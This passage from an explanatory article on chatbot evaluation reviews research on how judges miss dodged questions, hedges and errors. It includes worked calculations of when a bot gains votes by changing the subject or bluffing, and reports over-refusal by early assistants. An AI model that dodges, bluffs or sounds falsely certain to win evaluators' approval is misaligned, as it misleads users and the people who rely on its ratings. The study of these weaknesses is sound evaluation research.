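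A bot can also change the subject more subtly, by leading every user to the same few prepared topics. Guo and colleagues found signs of this in one of the six highest-ranked bots. Across all its chats, it used only 904 different topic words, such as names of films or politicians, while the other five used between 1,944 and 3,159. It repeated each word about 21 times on average, roughly twice as often as most of the others. Yet its average rating was 3.13 stars, within the others' range of 3.06 to 3.51.

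Most users talked to a given bot at most a few times, so they had little chance to notice that it kept returning to the same material. Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems*, warn that highly scripted conversations about a few topics may please users. They report that users who had talked to the same bot at least twice gave an average of 2.8 stars, slightly below the overall average of 3. This is consistent with users tiring of the scripts, but the difference is small, and returning users may be more demanding.

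What people look for also seems to affect their ratings. Venkatesh and colleagues recruited more than 2,000 Alexa users to rate how engaging the bots were, and the average rating was only 2.4 stars. The researchers suspect that people judge more harshly when asked to scrutinise one quality.

### How people react to dodged questions

Experiments on human speakers show more clearly when a change of subject goes unnoticed. In *The Artful Dodger* (2011), Rogers and Norton had 333 people watch a four-minute video of a mock political debate. Every viewer heard one speaker give the same answer about universal health care, but some heard the moderator ask about health care and others heard a question about illegal drug use. Afterwards, viewers had to choose which of four questions the moderator had asked.

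Among viewers with no special instructions, 88% remembered the question if the speaker had answered it, but only 39% if he had dodged it. Many of those who did not remember it thought the moderator had asked about health care. The answer was clearly about health care, since 94% of people who read it on its own recognised the topic.

When Rogers and Norton told viewers to watch for whether the speakers answered the questions, 69% remembered the dodged question, compared with 39% of viewers given no instructions. Among viewers told to pay attention to whether they liked the speakers, 25% remembered it. This is not significantly different from the 39%, and Rogers and Norton argue that viewers judge a speaker socially by default.

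Judges in chatbot comparisons are usually asked which bot they would prefer to talk to, which gives them a social aim. This may make them less likely to notice when a bot dodges a question than if they were asked whether it answered.

Two further experiments measured how dodging a question affects the speaker's reputation. Listeners rated from 1 to 6 how much they liked and trusted him and how honest and capable he seemed. In the second experiment, some listeners heard a question about the War on Terror, which has less to do with health care than drug use does. In the third, the speaker sometimes stumbled through the correct answer with pauses and "um"s.

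| What the speaker did | Listeners who remembered the question | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| **Second experiment** | | |
| Answered the question | 82% | 3.46 |
| Answered a similar question | 54% | 3.28 |
| Answered a very different question | 70% | 2.75 |
| **Third experiment** | | |
| Answered the question fluently | 84% | 3.31 |
| Answered the question haltingly | 84% | 2.78 |
| Answered a similar question fluently | 67% | 3.24 |

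Speakers who answered a similar question instead of the one asked were not rated significantly lower, and they were rated higher than speakers who answered the right question badly. Answering a very different question lowered ratings, and listeners who remembered the original question gave clearly lower ratings than those who did not (a correlation of −0.49). Remembering the original question made no difference when the speaker had answered a similar one.

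Listeners can remember a question without noticing or minding that the speaker dodged it. In the third experiment, two thirds of listeners knew that the question had been about drugs, yet they rated the dodger about as highly as a speaker who had answered. They may have accepted an answer about health care as a reasonable response to a question about drug use.

Applied to chatbots, these results suggest that a small change of subject is safer than a large one. If a partner asks which vaccines to get before a trip to Kenya, a bot might not lose votes by talking warmly about safaris, but it probably would by asking about Cheetos. This is another reason the abrupt proposals in Xu and colleagues' study are a poor test of BlenderBot's habit.

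However, the people in these experiments were listening to someone else's debate and could not go back, whereas a judge who reads a chat has the question on the page. In a fourth experiment, Rogers and Norton kept the text of the question on the screen while the speaker answered. This raised the share of viewers who remembered a dodged question from 39% to 88%.

Readers of a chat could do similarly well if they read the question. ACUTE-Eval makes them less likely to read it, because judges are supposed to ignore the partner's messages, which are greyed out. A judge who skims those messages may miss the question and notice only that the bot talks fluently about safaris.

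Rogers and Norton point out that taking part in a conversation could make a dodge more noticeable, but that it also demands a lot of attention. They did not test the effect of taking part.

### Evasion in Turing tests

Programmers used evasion in contests long before BlenderBot. The Loebner Prize, a yearly competition based on the Turing test, began in 1991, and entrants could at first restrict conversations to a topic of their choice. Joseph Weintraub won the first contest with his program PC Therapist. He chose the topic "whimsical conversation", in which an abrupt change of subject can pass for a joke.

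The best-known later example is Eugene Goostman, a program that posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine. At an event at the Royal Society in London in 2014, a third of the judges took it for a human after five-minute chats. Its supposed age and nationality excused gaps in its knowledge and mistakes in its English. It also avoided questions. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked it whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, it put off answering and asked where he was from.

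Two thirds of the judges were not fooled. Nobody tested the program without the evasions, so it's impossible to tell how much they helped. The judges also had to decide whether a speaker was a machine, and an evasive reply is weak evidence of that because people dodge questions too. Evasion would count much more against a program if the judges were rating how good it was to talk to.

Venkatesh and colleagues rejected the Turing test as a way to evaluate Alexa Prize bots, partly because they argue it rewards plausible replies that contain little information, which let a bot avoid the harder parts of conversation. They also think judges should assess the conversation, not try to unmask the bot. Asking judges which bot they would rather talk to means they no longer have to unmask one, but it reduces the reward for uninformative replies only if judges notice that the replies are uninformative.

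### When dodging pays

Whether a bot gains by dodging a hard question depends on how often it would get the answer wrong and on whether judges are more likely to notice an error or a dodge. Suppose, hypothetically, that either fault lowers the bot's win rate by 30 percentage points if the judge notices it, and that correct answers and unnoticed faults have no effect. Suppose also that the bot would get 40% of hard questions wrong and that judges notice 20% of dodges. Dodging would then lower its win rate on hard questions by 6 points on average, so dodging would be better than answering only if judges noticed more than half of the bot's errors.

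| Strategy | Chance of a fault | Chance that the judge notices it | Average cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge | 100% | 20% | 6.0 |
| Attempt an answer, inattentive judges | 40% | 25% | 3.0 |
| Attempt an answer, careful judges | 40% | 80% | 9.6 |

With inattentive judges, the bot should attempt an answer, because they will miss most of its mistakes. With judges who catch 80% of errors, it does better to dodge. In general, dodging pays if

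error rate × chance that an error is noticed > chance that a dodge is noticed

In this example, the balance tips when judges notice half of all errors (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2).

The 20% figure for dodges is plausible. In Rogers and Norton's first experiment, 39% of viewers without instructions picked the dodged question from four options. If everyone who had forgotten the question guessed at random, about 19% remembered it. But many who had forgotten it chose health care because of the speaker's answer, so the true share was probably somewhat higher.

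When the question stayed on the screen, 88% of viewers remembered it. If judges noticed the same share of dodges, a chatbot would lose 26.4 points by dodging. It would lose at most 12 points by attempting an answer, even if judges caught every error, so dodging would be a bad strategy.

Bluffing can lose a bot even fewer points. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, crowdworkers found errors in assertive replies at about a tenth of the researchers' rate. If judges noticed 10% of errors, a bot would lose only 1.2 points by attempting an answer. It would then have little reason to change the subject instead of making something up.

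More accurate bots also have less to gain from dodging. If a bot gets only 10% of hard questions wrong, it loses at most 3 points on average by attempting an answer, compared with 6 by dodging. The calculation leaves out any votes that correct answers may win. If each correct answer gained 5 points, the bot with a 40% error rate would gain back an average of 3 points per attempt. Even with careful judges, it would then lose 6.6 points per attempt, almost the same as by dodging.

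It may also be wrong to assume that judges penalize both faults equally when they notice them. They might forgive a bot for changing the subject more readily than for giving false medical advice. If a bot lost only 10 points when judges noticed it changing the subject, it would lose 2 on average, and changing the subject would work better than attempting an answer, even with inattentive judges. These figures don't apply to open refusals, which are much easier to notice than a quiet change of subject.

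These effects apply only to chats in which a hard question comes up, which is rare in small talk. If one comes up in 10% of chats, the advantage that dodging has among careful judges falls from 3.6 points to about 0.4. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take over 100,000 votes.

The calculation also shows a risk in improving only one of the judges' skills. Suppose researchers give judges a search engine, which raises the share of errors they notice from 25% to 80% but doesn't help them notice dodges. The bot's best strategy then changes from attempting an answer to avoiding the question. A developer who trains a bot on these judges' votes could produce one that makes fewer false statements because it answers fewer questions.

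## Whether refusals, hedges and vague answers win votes

A chatbot can avoid a question by replying vaguely, refusing, hedging, answering only part of it or asking a question of its own. Some of these replies are good. Most people would want a bot to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, and "I don't know" is the right reply when the bot doesn't have the answer.

Whether a refusal, hedge or vague answer wins votes depends on the other reply. "I can't answer that" should beat instructions for poisoning someone and lose to a correct explanation of how vaccines work. If the other reply is false, the result depends on whether the judge notices the error and how much they care about it.

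### Vague replies

Adiwardana and colleagues at Google wanted Meena's evaluation to stop bots from doing well by saying very little. They point out that some bots answer "I don't know" to many messages, so they asked crowdworkers whether each reply was specific to its context as well as whether it made sense. If someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but would fit dozens of other conversations, while a reply about Roger Federer is specific.

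None of GenericBot's "I don't know" and "ok" replies counted as specific, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's, so GenericBot fell behind once the researchers averaged the scores for making sense and being specific. In live chats, people made sense 97% of the time and had an average score of 86%, which implies that only about 75% of their messages were specific. A bot can therefore be vague fairly often and still resemble a person.

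This scoring discourages vagueness, but it can encourage guessing. A reply that makes sense and is specific gets one point, a sensible but vague reply gets half a point, and any other reply gets zero. If someone asks when a bridge opened, "I don't know" gets half a point. An exact year gets a full point if the crowdworker accepts it and zero if the worker notices that it is wrong, because the instructions class factual errors as not making sense. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know" if workers accept the guess more than half the time.

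For example, a bot might guess wrong 60% of the time. If workers noticed every error, guessing would earn it an average of 0.4 points, less than admitting ignorance would. If they noticed only a quarter of the errors, guessing would earn it an average of 0.85 points.

Crowdworkers scored each of these replies on its own, so they never compared "I don't know" with another reply. The results show that asking about specificity lowers a vague bot's score, but they don't show how often a vague reply would beat a wrong one in a direct vote.

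### Refusals when judges look for harm

Refusals can win easily if judges are looking for harm. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a case of this. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model that offered two replies at each turn. In one task, they asked for help or advice and chose the more helpful reply. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more *harmful* one, so the researchers could infer that the other reply was safer.

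The researchers collected about 44,000 of these harm comparisons and used them, along with the helpfulness comparisons, to train new versions of the assistant. A reply like "I can't answer that" is never the more harmful one, so a bot could score very well on the harm comparisons by recognising risky requests and refusing them. Many early versions were too cautious, and some recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

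The researchers would have preferred a bot that explained why a request was harmful and perhaps talked the user out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation". But crowdworkers always picked the worse reply, and the conversation continued from there, so the data contained few skilful responses to harmful requests.

Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, changed the instructions for comparing finished models. If two replies were similarly harmless, judges now had to choose the more nuanced, open and thoughtful one over the more evasive one. The table shows how the instructions could change the result when a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The outcomes shown are expected from the instructions, not measured.

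| Question to judges | A refusal against a reply that names a hacking app | A refusal against a reply that explains why hacking is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which reply is less harmful? | Refusal wins | Roughly even |
| Which is less harmful or, if they are equal, less evasive? | Refusal wins | Explanation wins |
| Which is more helpful? | Refusal probably loses | Refusal probably loses |

Under the new instructions, an assistant trained on the old data to be both helpful and harmless lost ground in the harmlessness comparisons during the later stages of its training, which fits this pattern. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was becoming more evasive. Its replies were probably not becoming more harmful, because its score on a separate automatic measure of harmfulness improved during training.

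The new instructions may also explain why this assistant beat one trained only to be helpful by a much smaller margin on harmlessness than in the earlier study. This is less certain because Bai and colleagues had also switched to different crowdworkers and better underlying models.

People can also favour refusals when asked about trust. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), participants read short stories in which someone gives a robot an unsafe command. They gave the robot an average trust rating of 2.84 when it obeyed, 6.11 when it refused and mentioned the risk of hurting someone, and 6.20 when it refused and proposed a safer alternative. These refusals were compared with a dangerous action, and the participants had not given the command themselves.

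### Refusals in Arena votes

Arena voters write their own prompts, usually want an answer and choose the better reply. Refusals do very badly. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 votes, each on a pair of replies to a single prompt. He labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a program to classify the rest. The program was 88% accurate on replies held back for testing.

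The program separated two kinds of refusal. In an ethical refusal, the bot cites safety, law or morality, as when it declines to explain how to hack a computer. In a technical refusal, it cites a limitation, such as having no access to the current gold price. If the bot stated a concern or limitation but still attempted the task, Pasch called the reply a disclaimer.

| Type of reply | Share of replies | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
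|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |

An ethical refusal beat an ordinary answer in only 4% of votes. After adjusting for which models were competing, the length of their replies and other factors, Pasch still found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21.

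Many of the refusals were probably unnecessary. OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects harmful content, did not flag 70% of the prompts that led to ethical refusals. The unflagged prompts included requests for jokes and for ways to cheat in video games. But even when the tool had flagged the prompt, refusals won only 11% of votes, compared with 7% when it had not. For prompts about illegal activity, refusals won 15% of votes and tied in 51%, perhaps because both models often refused.

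Pasch did not check whether the winning answers were correct or harmful. A model without current data that answers a question about today's gold price has to make up a figure or give an old one. A technical refusal is more honest, but the analysis can't show how often technical refusals lost to invented answers. Newer assistants that search the web should need such refusals less.

Occasional refusals would lower a bot's overall Arena score only slightly. Ethical refusals won about 14% of votes, excluding ties. If a bot refused 2.7% of prompts at that win rate and otherwise matched its rivals, it would win 49% of votes overall and score about 7 points lower. A bot that refused 10% of prompts would lose about 25 points. The leading models are often closer together than that, so a developer who wants to come first has a reason to reduce refusals, whether or not they are justified.

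### What users do after a refusal

The prompts that lead to refusals differ from other prompts, which makes the effect of refusing hard to isolate. But language models write with some randomness, so the same model may refuse a prompt once and answer a nearly identical one another time. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this to compare how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer, in logs of potentially risky conversations with 15 models.

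He got precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and dataset. In seven of them, a refusal significantly reduced the share of users who continued, by 3 to 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 from March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect.

These effects measure something different from the 4% win rate, beside which they seem small. A user who has just read a refusal may write again to rephrase the request, and Kireyev thinks such persistence explains why one model's estimate was positive. An Arena voter, however, sees the refusal next to another model's reply and can get the answer there. As with long replies, seeing two replies side by side may exaggerate a difference that matters less to someone using only one chatbot.

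### Partial answers

A bot can often partially comply with a request by declining the dangerous part and helping with the rest. If someone asks how to get into a locked car, it might explain how to reach a locksmith or roadside assistance without describing how thieves do it. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants rated five response strategies, from direct refusal to full compliance. They rated direct refusal worst and, excluding full compliance, partial compliance best.

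Even when participants judged whether a reply was ethically appropriate, the type of response accounted for about 22% of the variation in their judgments, and the user's intent for less than 0.1%. So asking about ethics instead of satisfaction doesn't guarantee that people will approve of refusing a user with bad intentions.

OpenAI reports a similar advantage for partial answers in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). It trained one model to refuse unsafe requests and another to be as helpful as it safely could. Human reviewers found the second model substantially more useful and about as safe. Because the first model also answered many requests, the result doesn't show how often a partial answer beats a refusal to the same prompt.

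Pasch's figures also suggest that people prefer some help to none. Ethical disclaimers won 27% of votes against ordinary answers, compared with 4% for ethical refusals. An ethical refusal that was one standard deviation longer than average was about 9 percentage points more likely to win, perhaps because it gave reasons or suggested alternatives.

### Admitting ignorance or giving a false answer

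To test whether people prefer "I don't know" to a false answer, researchers have to know which answers are false. For *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore had GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro write a correct answer, a deliberately false one and a refusal for each of 36 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. They then showed each of 599 participants 18 questions, with one reply per question.

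Participants rated their satisfaction with every reply from 1 to 5. The averages for correct and false answers are approximate, calculated from their combined average in the group that saw no refusals (3.38) and the typical gap between them (0.75).

| Reply | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | about 3.8 |
| False answer | about 3.0 |
| Refusal with a reason, 2 of 18 replies | 1.9 |
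| Refusal with a reason, 4 of 18 replies | 1.4 |
| Refusal without a reason | 1.2 |

Participants also rated the accuracy of each answer, and on average gave false answers 0.8 points less than correct ones. So they noticed something was wrong at least some of the time, but still found a doubtful answer more satisfying than no answer.

A bot trained to maximize these ratings would always do better to guess than to refuse. Even if its answers were certain to be wrong, it would average 3.0 by answering and at most 1.9 by refusing. Better fact-checking by users would change this only if it made them much less satisfied with false answers.

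Nahar and colleagues found no sign that seeing a bot refuse some questions made people trust its other answers more. Participants considered a bot's answers about equally accurate whether it never refused, refused occasionally or refused often.

Ratings of a whole conversation may not show how much people dislike an occasional refusal. Participants who got two refusals with reasons among their 18 replies had an average satisfaction of 3.21, slightly below the 3.38 in the group without refusals. A judge who compares two long chats might therefore barely penalize a bot for admitting ignorance once or twice.

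These ratings are of single replies, and votes between two replies could turn out differently. Seeing a refusal beside a confident answer might make the judge wonder whether the answer is reliable. The participants also hadn't asked the questions themselves and had nothing to lose if an answer was wrong. Someone who needs to know whether two medicines are safe together may well prefer a refusal to an invented answer.

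Researchers can avoid relying on such preferences by deciding in advance when a refusal should win. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) does this for legal questions that a model must answer from supplied documents. A reply that declines beats one that attempts an answer if the documents don't contain it, and loses if they do, so a bot gains nothing by always refusing or always guessing. When the documents contain the answer and both replies attempt it, further rules compare whether the replies are supported, correct and complete.

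### Hedged answers

A hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but I think it's Nouakchott", still answers the question, so it should lose a bot fewer votes than a refusal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people penalize hedges by examining four datasets of paired texts used to train a reward model, the program that scores replies during training. Hedges appeared in 4.5% of the preferred texts and 5.0% of the rejected ones. In direct comparisons, people preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones.

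Expressions of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", were also slightly more common in rejected texts. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people are biased against uncertainty rather than in favour of certainty.

The datasets don't show whether hedging itself lost votes. Models may hedge more on hard questions, where their answers are also worse, and Zhou and colleagues did not check which texts were correct. Pasch's category of technical disclaimers includes replies that still give an answer, such as a prediction of a football team's line-up that opens with a warning that the model can't be sure. Replies in this category won 25% of votes against ordinary answers, but the questions may have been harder and the rest of the reply may have been weaker.

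Zhou and colleagues removed this problem when they tested the reward model. They asked for the capital of a country and supplied only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's", without naming a city, so the answer's correctness can't have affected the scores. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, those expressing certainty 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. A small difference in people's choices apparently became a large one in the reward model trained on those choices.

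Later tests show that this penalty can outweigh correctness. *One Bias After Another* (2026) added expressions of uncertainty to answers and measured how reliably several reward models picked the right one. When the correct answer contained a hedge, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%, which means they sometimes picked an unhedged wrong answer only because the correct one sounded unsure. Because reward models are programs, the figure doesn't show how often people would make the same mistake.

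### Whether the penalty makes models guess

If reward models penalize hedges, chatbots trained with those reward models should sound more certain. Zhou and colleagues found signs of this in models from 2023 or earlier. In the GPT-3 family, the versions without training on human preferences used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the version with that training used more expressions of certainty than hedges. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of research on how models express doubt, cites later work that found a bias towards certainty both in a reward model and in a language model trained directly on preferences.

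This evidence is about wording. A model that drops "I think" from an answer it would have given anyway does not guess more often, although users may rely on the answer more. Penalties on refusals, like those in Nahar and colleagues' ratings, encourage guessing more directly, because a model can avoid the penalty only by answering.

The older models often expressed unjustified certainty. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine of them multiple-choice questions with four options, 47% of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong, compared with 68% of hedged answers, so hedging was still some indication that an answer was more likely to be wrong.

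Hedges can help users even if they lose votes. In a game about obscure capital cities, Zhou and colleagues showed participants a bot's answer and let them either rely on it or look up the capital. When the bot hedged only its wrong answers, participants made the right decision 97% of the time. In a separate test that showed only the opening of each reply, participants relied on plain openings about 90% of the time, almost as often as on openings that expressed certainty, so leaving out hedges had nearly the same effect as claiming certainty.

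The benefit of hedging depends on whether the hedges fall on wrong answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59% of an AI partner's wrong messages when it didn't hedge them. When the researchers added hedges to every wrong message and no correct ones, acceptance fell to 34%. When the hedges instead followed the AI's own estimate of its uncertainty, they fell on 29 wrong messages and 13 correct ones, and the researchers found no significant effect.

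A judge may be right to dislike a hedge if the bot hedges at random, but a single answer can't show whether it does. Suppose a bot says "probably" only when it has a 70% chance of being right. Its hedges are perfectly calibrated, but 70% of them are attached to correct answers, so they look unnecessary to a judge who checks. Judges would have to see many of the bot's answers, and know which were correct, to tell useful hedges from needless ones.

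### Clarifying questions

A chatbot that replies with a question may be avoiding an answer or trying to give a better one. If someone asks who won the World Cup, it makes sense to ask which year and whether they mean the men's or women's tournament. But a judge who votes immediately may prefer a reply that names a winner, even if it is for the wrong tournament.

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) deals with this by waiting to judge a clarifying question until the conversation has continued. Simulated users answer the question, and the method checks whether the bot's next reply gives the answer each user expected. It compares this with the result of answering directly. If the two do equally well, the method prefers the direct answer, so a bot gains nothing by asking unnecessary questions.

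Even if people wait for the final answer before judging, their judgment may be unreliable if a clarifying question changes how they read that answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 participants everyday decisions to make with an AI assistant. Only some assistants asked clarifying questions first. The researchers made some of the final replies violate a requirement the user had stated explicitly.

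Participants felt better understood and were more satisfied when the assistant had asked questions. But they spent less time checking its replies and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were especially likely to accept an error about the same part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. For example, a traveller might ask for a hotel within ten minutes' walk of the station. If the assistant asks whether they prefer a quiet or a lively street, they may assume it has taken care of the location and not notice that the hotel it suggests is 25 minutes away.

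## Designing a comparison that can detect these weaknesses

Two bots can differ greatly and still tie in a vote if the conversations never reveal the difference. Xu and colleagues tested safer versions of BlenderBot, including one with a filter trained on attempts to provoke bots. The filter was triggered so rarely in ordinary chats that this version behaved almost exactly like the original, and the vote was a tie. The researchers then had both bots reply in 180 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a bot. Judges found 94.4% of the filtered bot's replies acceptable, but only 55.0% of the original's.

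Researchers who want to detect false statements or evasive answers can build conversations around those weaknesses in the same way:

1. Name the weakness and decide what counts as an instance of it.
2. Assign topics, including some that the partner knows well.
3. Tell partners to ask follow-up questions.
4. Set the length of the chats.
5. Ask separately which bot people prefer, whether its answers are correct and whether it answered the question.
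6. Have someone other than the partner check the facts.
7. Fix the number of votes before collecting any.

### The weakness and the topics

A definition is precise enough if two strangers would mark the same reply the same way. Researchers could define a false statement as any name, date, number or rule that a reliable source contradicts, and an evasive answer as any reply that leaves the question unanswered. They could label an honest "I don't know" separately, since they may not want to penalize it.

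The topics then depend on which weakness the comparison is meant to detect. Open-ended chats mostly produced ties on trust and safety, so Petrova and colleagues recommend scenarios designed to test those qualities, such as requests for high-stakes advice.

Assigning topics does not by itself make a test harder. Ji and colleagues let workers choose their own topics in two rounds, then assigned topics in a third. The bots' scores in the third round had a correlation of 0.98 with their scores in the first. But the assigned topics came from the character descriptions given to half of the bots, so a worker might have asked a bot about its character's dog. To test accuracy, a topic has to lead to questions with checkable answers that a bot could get wrong.

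Partners who know a topic well can think of such questions and recognise a wrong answer. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) let clinicians put their own questions to two unnamed assistants and vote. One clinician caught an error that few other voters would have noticed. An assistant had described a balloon-shaped structure in a brain cell, but the image showed the flame-shaped tangle typical of Alzheimer's disease.

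Using expert voters does not guarantee that votes will depend on accuracy. Clinicians gave a reason for 153 of their votes. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and only about a fifth concerned accuracy. This may be because both answers were often accurate, but it is safer to ask voters about accuracy directly.

Familiar topics also have a drawback, because people tend to pick popular hobbies that bots may know unusually well. Researchers can balance this by giving each partner one familiar topic and one drawn at random from a list. Both bots should get the same topics.

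### Instructions and length

Xu and colleagues' collection of provocative conversations shows how much the instructions given to a bot's human partner can matter. In chats of 14 turns, counting both speakers, crowdworkers tried to get a bot to say something unsafe while keeping the conversation natural. They marked each reply as safe or unsafe, and three other people checked the marks. Many workers began by using obvious profanity. New instructions advised them to ask open questions about sensitive topics instead.

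The researchers estimated how several factors changed the odds that a message was unsafe, meaning the probability that it was unsafe divided by the probability that it was safe. The table shows their coefficients converted to percentages.

| Factor | Odds of an unsafe bot reply, according to later raters | Odds of an unsafe bot reply, according to the partner | Odds of an unsafe message from the partner |
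|---|---|---|---|
| Each further message in the chat | +15% | +15% | +12% |
| New instructions | +21% | +101% | −30% |
| Each further chat by the same worker | +4% | +3% | +8% |

With the new instructions, partners wrote fewer unsafe messages themselves but got more unsafe replies. Each additional message multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.15 (a coefficient of 0.14), so the odds rose about fivefold between the second message and the fourteenth. Xu and colleagues conclude that specific instructions are important, and that chats should be long enough for partners to find out what works against a particular bot.

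These figures concern unsafe replies, and factual errors may behave differently. Partners' messages also became more offensive as the chats went on, and the bots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages but only 12.9% of harmless ones. Some of the effect of length may therefore come from escalating insults, which would not happen in a chat about an ordinary topic such as beekeeping.

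*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) provides separate evidence, from tests on medical questions, that follow-up messages can bring out factual errors in language models. When a model began with the correct answer, the researchers repeatedly suggested wrong ones in later messages. Models kept the correct answer less often than they chose it when shown it alongside one wrong answer in a single message. A bot can therefore answer the first question correctly and then fail when its partner suggests a wrong answer.

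A follow-up as simple as "Why?" can expose a shallow answer. In an example from *ChatMatch* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2022), a person asks a bot about its hobby and learns that it plays the drums. When the person asks why, the bot says it's just something it has always done. The question is a good way to find out whether the bot has anything more to say about the subject, although Yang and colleagues complain that people's blunt questions make bots sound dull, and they show the same bot having a livelier conversation with another bot.

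Partners can work from a short list of follow-ups:

- Ask for a reason or a detail.
- Apply the answer to a particular case.
- Question an answer that was right.
- Repeat the question once if the bot did not answer it.

The last one helps to distinguish a bot that drifted off the subject from one that won't answer.

Follow-ups are easier to ask if each bot has its own chat. If one bot answers a question and the other changes the subject, no single follow-up suits both. Petrova and colleagues sent every message to both assistants at once because separate conversations can diverge until they are hard to compare. Asking the same main questions in separate chats keeps the conversations comparable while letting partners respond to what each bot said.

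Another option is to give both bots an identical history and compare only their next replies, as Xu and colleagues did with their 180 conversations. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of 22 model configurations, uses both approaches. In some tasks all the models continue the same conversation, and in others each model continues from its own earlier replies. An identical history makes the comparison more precise, but it can't show whether a bot would have steered the conversation away from the hard question.

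Researchers should fix the number of questions beforehand, since it determines the length of the chat. A greeting and four questions with one follow-up each take nine messages from the partner, or 18 turns counting both speakers. If people decide when to stop, as on the French voting site Compar:IA, long and short chats may differ in ways other than length. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of that site, also cautions that the number of turns doesn't show how carefully anyone read them.

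Partners should talk to the bots in random order. Xu and colleagues' workers got better at provoking bots with each chat, so a bot that everyone talks to second could look worse than it is. The researchers warn against comparing bots by how often they misbehaved during data collection, because the workers' skill varied.

### Separate questions for separate qualities

Ji and colleagues had workers rate their agreement with seven statements, such as "The chatbot stays on topic," from 0 to 100 after each chat. The researchers then adjusted the scores for how generous each worker was and how widely that worker's scores varied. After this adjustment, one bot scored 0.49 for being interesting and −0.07 for staying on topic, while another scored −0.19 and 0.40, a contrast that a single question would have hidden.

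Some questions add more information than others. Across the ten bots, scores for being interesting and being fun had a correlation of 0.99, so one of the two questions would have been enough. The correlation between scores for being interesting and staying on topic was only 0.60.

Ji and colleagues also gave workers a button to press whenever the topic changed. Workers could then choose "The chatbot just changed the topic" or one of the options for changes they had made themselves. The researchers do not report how often workers used the button, but it would let workers record topic changes as they happen, so judges who read the chat later would not have to notice them.

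It is better to ask evaluators whether each reply is correct and whether it answers the question, as in ABC-Eval, than to ask them to compare replies on these points. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) tested whether replies were reasonable continuations of conversations written by professional scriptwriters. In a pilot study, people struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable, and forcing them to choose produced noisy answers, so the researchers switched to asking whether each reply was reasonable.

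Ideally, different people should answer the different questions, so that a bot's charm doesn't raise its rating for accuracy. *Hy-MultiTurn* takes a similar precaution with its AI judges, which assess one criterion at a time.

Accuracy is misleading without the share of questions answered. *Found in Conversation* (2026) uses a program to sort each reply into one of seven types, including refusals, hedges, clarifying questions and attempts at an answer, and scores only the attempts. In a comparison of two bots, researchers should report how many questions each one attempted as well. Suppose two bots have these results:

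| | Cautious bot | Eager bot |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 90% | 99% |
| Answers that are correct | 95% | 85% |
| All questions with a correct answer | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| All questions with a false answer | 4.5% | 14.9% |

The bots give nearly the same number of correct answers, but the one that answers more questions gives three times as many false ones. That might not matter for film trivia, but someone asking about medicines should choose the bot that answers fewer.

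### Someone else checks the facts

A partner told to look for faults may also become quicker to see them. With Xu and colleagues' new instructions, the odds that partners rated a reply unsafe doubled, but the odds that later raters did so rose by only 21%. The bots' behaviour can't explain this gap, because both groups judged the same replies. The instructions probably also changed what partners regarded as unsafe, although later raters may have overlooked some subtle cases.

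For factual questions, the person chatting with the bot can write down the expected answer and a source beforehand. After the chat, someone should rewrite the bot's claims as plain sentences, because assertive wording makes errors harder to notice. A checker who doesn't know which bot made the claims then compares them with the source.

Breaking model answers down into short statements that can each be verified is slow. When people did this for *KnowMT-Bench* (2025), a test of long answers in conversations, the first round of review took about 200 hours, at 10 to 20 minutes per item, and a second took another 100.

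### A planted-flaw check

Before relying on judges' votes, researchers can test whether a known flaw changes them. They take a finished conversation and make copies that each differ from it in one reply. Suppose a beekeeper asks how long a queen bee takes to develop from egg to adult. In the original, the bot correctly says about 16 days. In one copy it says 21 days, which is right for a worker bee. In another it asks what the beekeeper plans to do with the honey.

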